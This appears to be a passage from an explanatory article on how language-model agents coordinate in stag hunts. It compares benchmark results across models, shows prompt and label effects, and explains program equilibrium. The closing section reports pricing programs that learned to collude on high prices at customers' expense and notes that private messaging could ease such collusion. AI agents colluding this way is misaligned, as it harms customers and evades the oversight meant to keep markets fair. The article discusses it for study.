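Seeing more of each other's choices hurt agents when everyone shared the benefit. In another of Ilami and Heydari's games, agents contributed tokens towards a hidden target, and once they reached it, everyone received a reward in every remaining round. Agents earned 23% less when they could see everyone's contributions than when they could see nobody's, probably because they copied the free riders.

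### How much models differ

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of stag hunts, with 317 among its 1,535 stories about risks from AI. Each story has the structure of a simple two-player game. The same model advised each player separately, without knowing what it had told the other. Across 15 models, the models advised both players to hunt stag 57% of the time and to hunt hare 19% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the advice didn't match or the model gave no usable answer.

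The table compares these results with those from the prisoner's dilemmas in the same collection. The last column shows results when the prompt contained only the payoffs and neutrally labeled options.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate | Stag hunt as a story, both choose stag | Stag hunt as bare payoffs, both choose stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 40% |
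| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 79% | 1% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 57% | – |

How often an AI agent cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma is a poor guide to how often it hunts stag. Gemini 3 Flash rarely cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma but usually hunts stag, as a selfish player who trusted its partner would. Claude Opus 4.5 almost always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, even though this lowers its own payoff, but is less willing to hunt stag.

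A tendency to hunt stag is also less useful with a cautious partner. When Cobben and colleagues combined the answers of different models, joint stag hunting fell by about 7 points on average and by 22 points for Gemini 3 Flash.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The cooperation rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Between generations, it fell from 50% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8% to 57% in Google's Flash series. But these figures come from games such as the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games, not from stag hunts.

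Affonso included two stag hunts, with required confidences of 67% and 75%, but gives no separate results for them. They count towards a "coordination" score, which ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85. This score combines six games and counts it as coordination when both players hunt hare, so it doesn't show whether the models hunt stag together.

All of these models are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026. Behaviour in other games has changed a lot between model generations, so a team that relies on its agents to hunt stag should retest them after every upgrade.

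### Prompts, labels and textbook knowledge

A short instruction can change a model's choice. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) described a stag hunt on a grid and asked models which animal to pursue. A stag caught together was worth 5 points and a hare 1. In the paper's example, adding the sentence "You are risk averse." changed the answer from "Stag" to "Hare".

The ten-agent experiment, by contrast, encouraged agents to choose stag. Its instructions called the game a "stag hunt" and said that when the group coordinates on stag, "everyone earns far more than by hunting Hare". The agents may therefore have needed to build less trust themselves.

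Neutral labels remove such hints, but a model may still choose for reasons other than the payoffs. Llama 3.2 3B almost never chose stag when it saw only the payoffs. But in that format it also failed every version of a game in which one option is best for everybody, so it was probably responding to the label or position of the options rather than to risk. When the same games were presented as stories, it nearly always got the easier game right and usually chose stag in the stag hunt. Yet it could identify the type of game behind a story only 11% of the time, so the wording of the stories may have made stag sound like the right thing to do.

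Stronger models often recognise the game. GPT-5.1 identified it 97% of the time, even though the stories avoid game-theory terms. An LLM was probably trained on many explanations of the stag hunt, and may have learned that hunting stag together is the better outcome. But those explanations also cover why hare is safer, so recognising the game doesn't determine which to choose. GPT-5.1 chose stag for both players in only 55% of the stories.

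Reading about other games can also make agents more pessimistic. Madmoun and Lahlou gave groups of agents lessons that another AI had written about earlier games, many of which rewarded defection. In a later public goods game, these groups earned 27% less than groups that had played no earlier games. Groups that played the same earlier games but received only bland advice did better than both.

### Programs that can read each other

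Unlike people, software agents can let others inspect the code that will make their decision. In *Program equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing.

In the running example, a program called Match hunts stag if the other program's text is identical to its own and hunts hare otherwise. The table shows what your program earns.

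| Your program | Other submits Match | Other always hunts stag | Other always hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match** | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| **Always stag** | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| **Always hare** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If both players submit Match, both hunt stag, and neither can do better by submitting a different program. A player who submits Match never hunts stag alone, so they are as safe as if they always hunted hare, and they sometimes get a higher payoff. Match works like an assurance contract that needs no court to enforce it. It also sustains cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because a player who submits a different program loses the other's cooperation.

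The idea also works when a hunt needs only a majority. In the five-player hunt that needs three, each program could count how many players submitted that same program and hunt stag if at least three did. The hunt then succeeds even if two players submit something else. But as with any assurance contract, everybody submitting "always hare" is still an equilibrium.

Match is also so strict that it refuses to hunt stag with a program that always hunts stag, or with one that differs from it by a single space. A more flexible program could run the other program and copy its choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) solves this by giving the program a small chance of hunting stag without running the other program first. If that chance is 1%, two of these programs always hunt stag together, after an average of about 100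 nested runs. Against a program that always hunts hare, the flexible program loses only 0.05 on average, because it has a 1% chance of missing out on a hare worth 5.

LLMs are much harder to check than a one-line program. Predicting an LLM's choice from its code and weights takes a great deal of work, and the choice also depends on its instructions and often on chance. Two identical models can choose differently because one has been told that it is risk averse. An LLM could let a simple program such as Match decide for it, but the other players would still need proof that the program they had read was the one making the decision.

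### When people would rather they hunted hare

The agents' payoffs may not include the effects of their actions on other people. Affonso cites research by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high together without being told to collude. High prices are the stag for the sellers, but they come at the customers' expense.

Preventing pricing agents from colluding calls for the opposite of what helps a useful team cooperate. Letting the agents message each other privately or read each other's code could make collusion easier. A single agent that always undercuts the others is enough to stop a scheme that needs every seller, but not one that needs only a majority.
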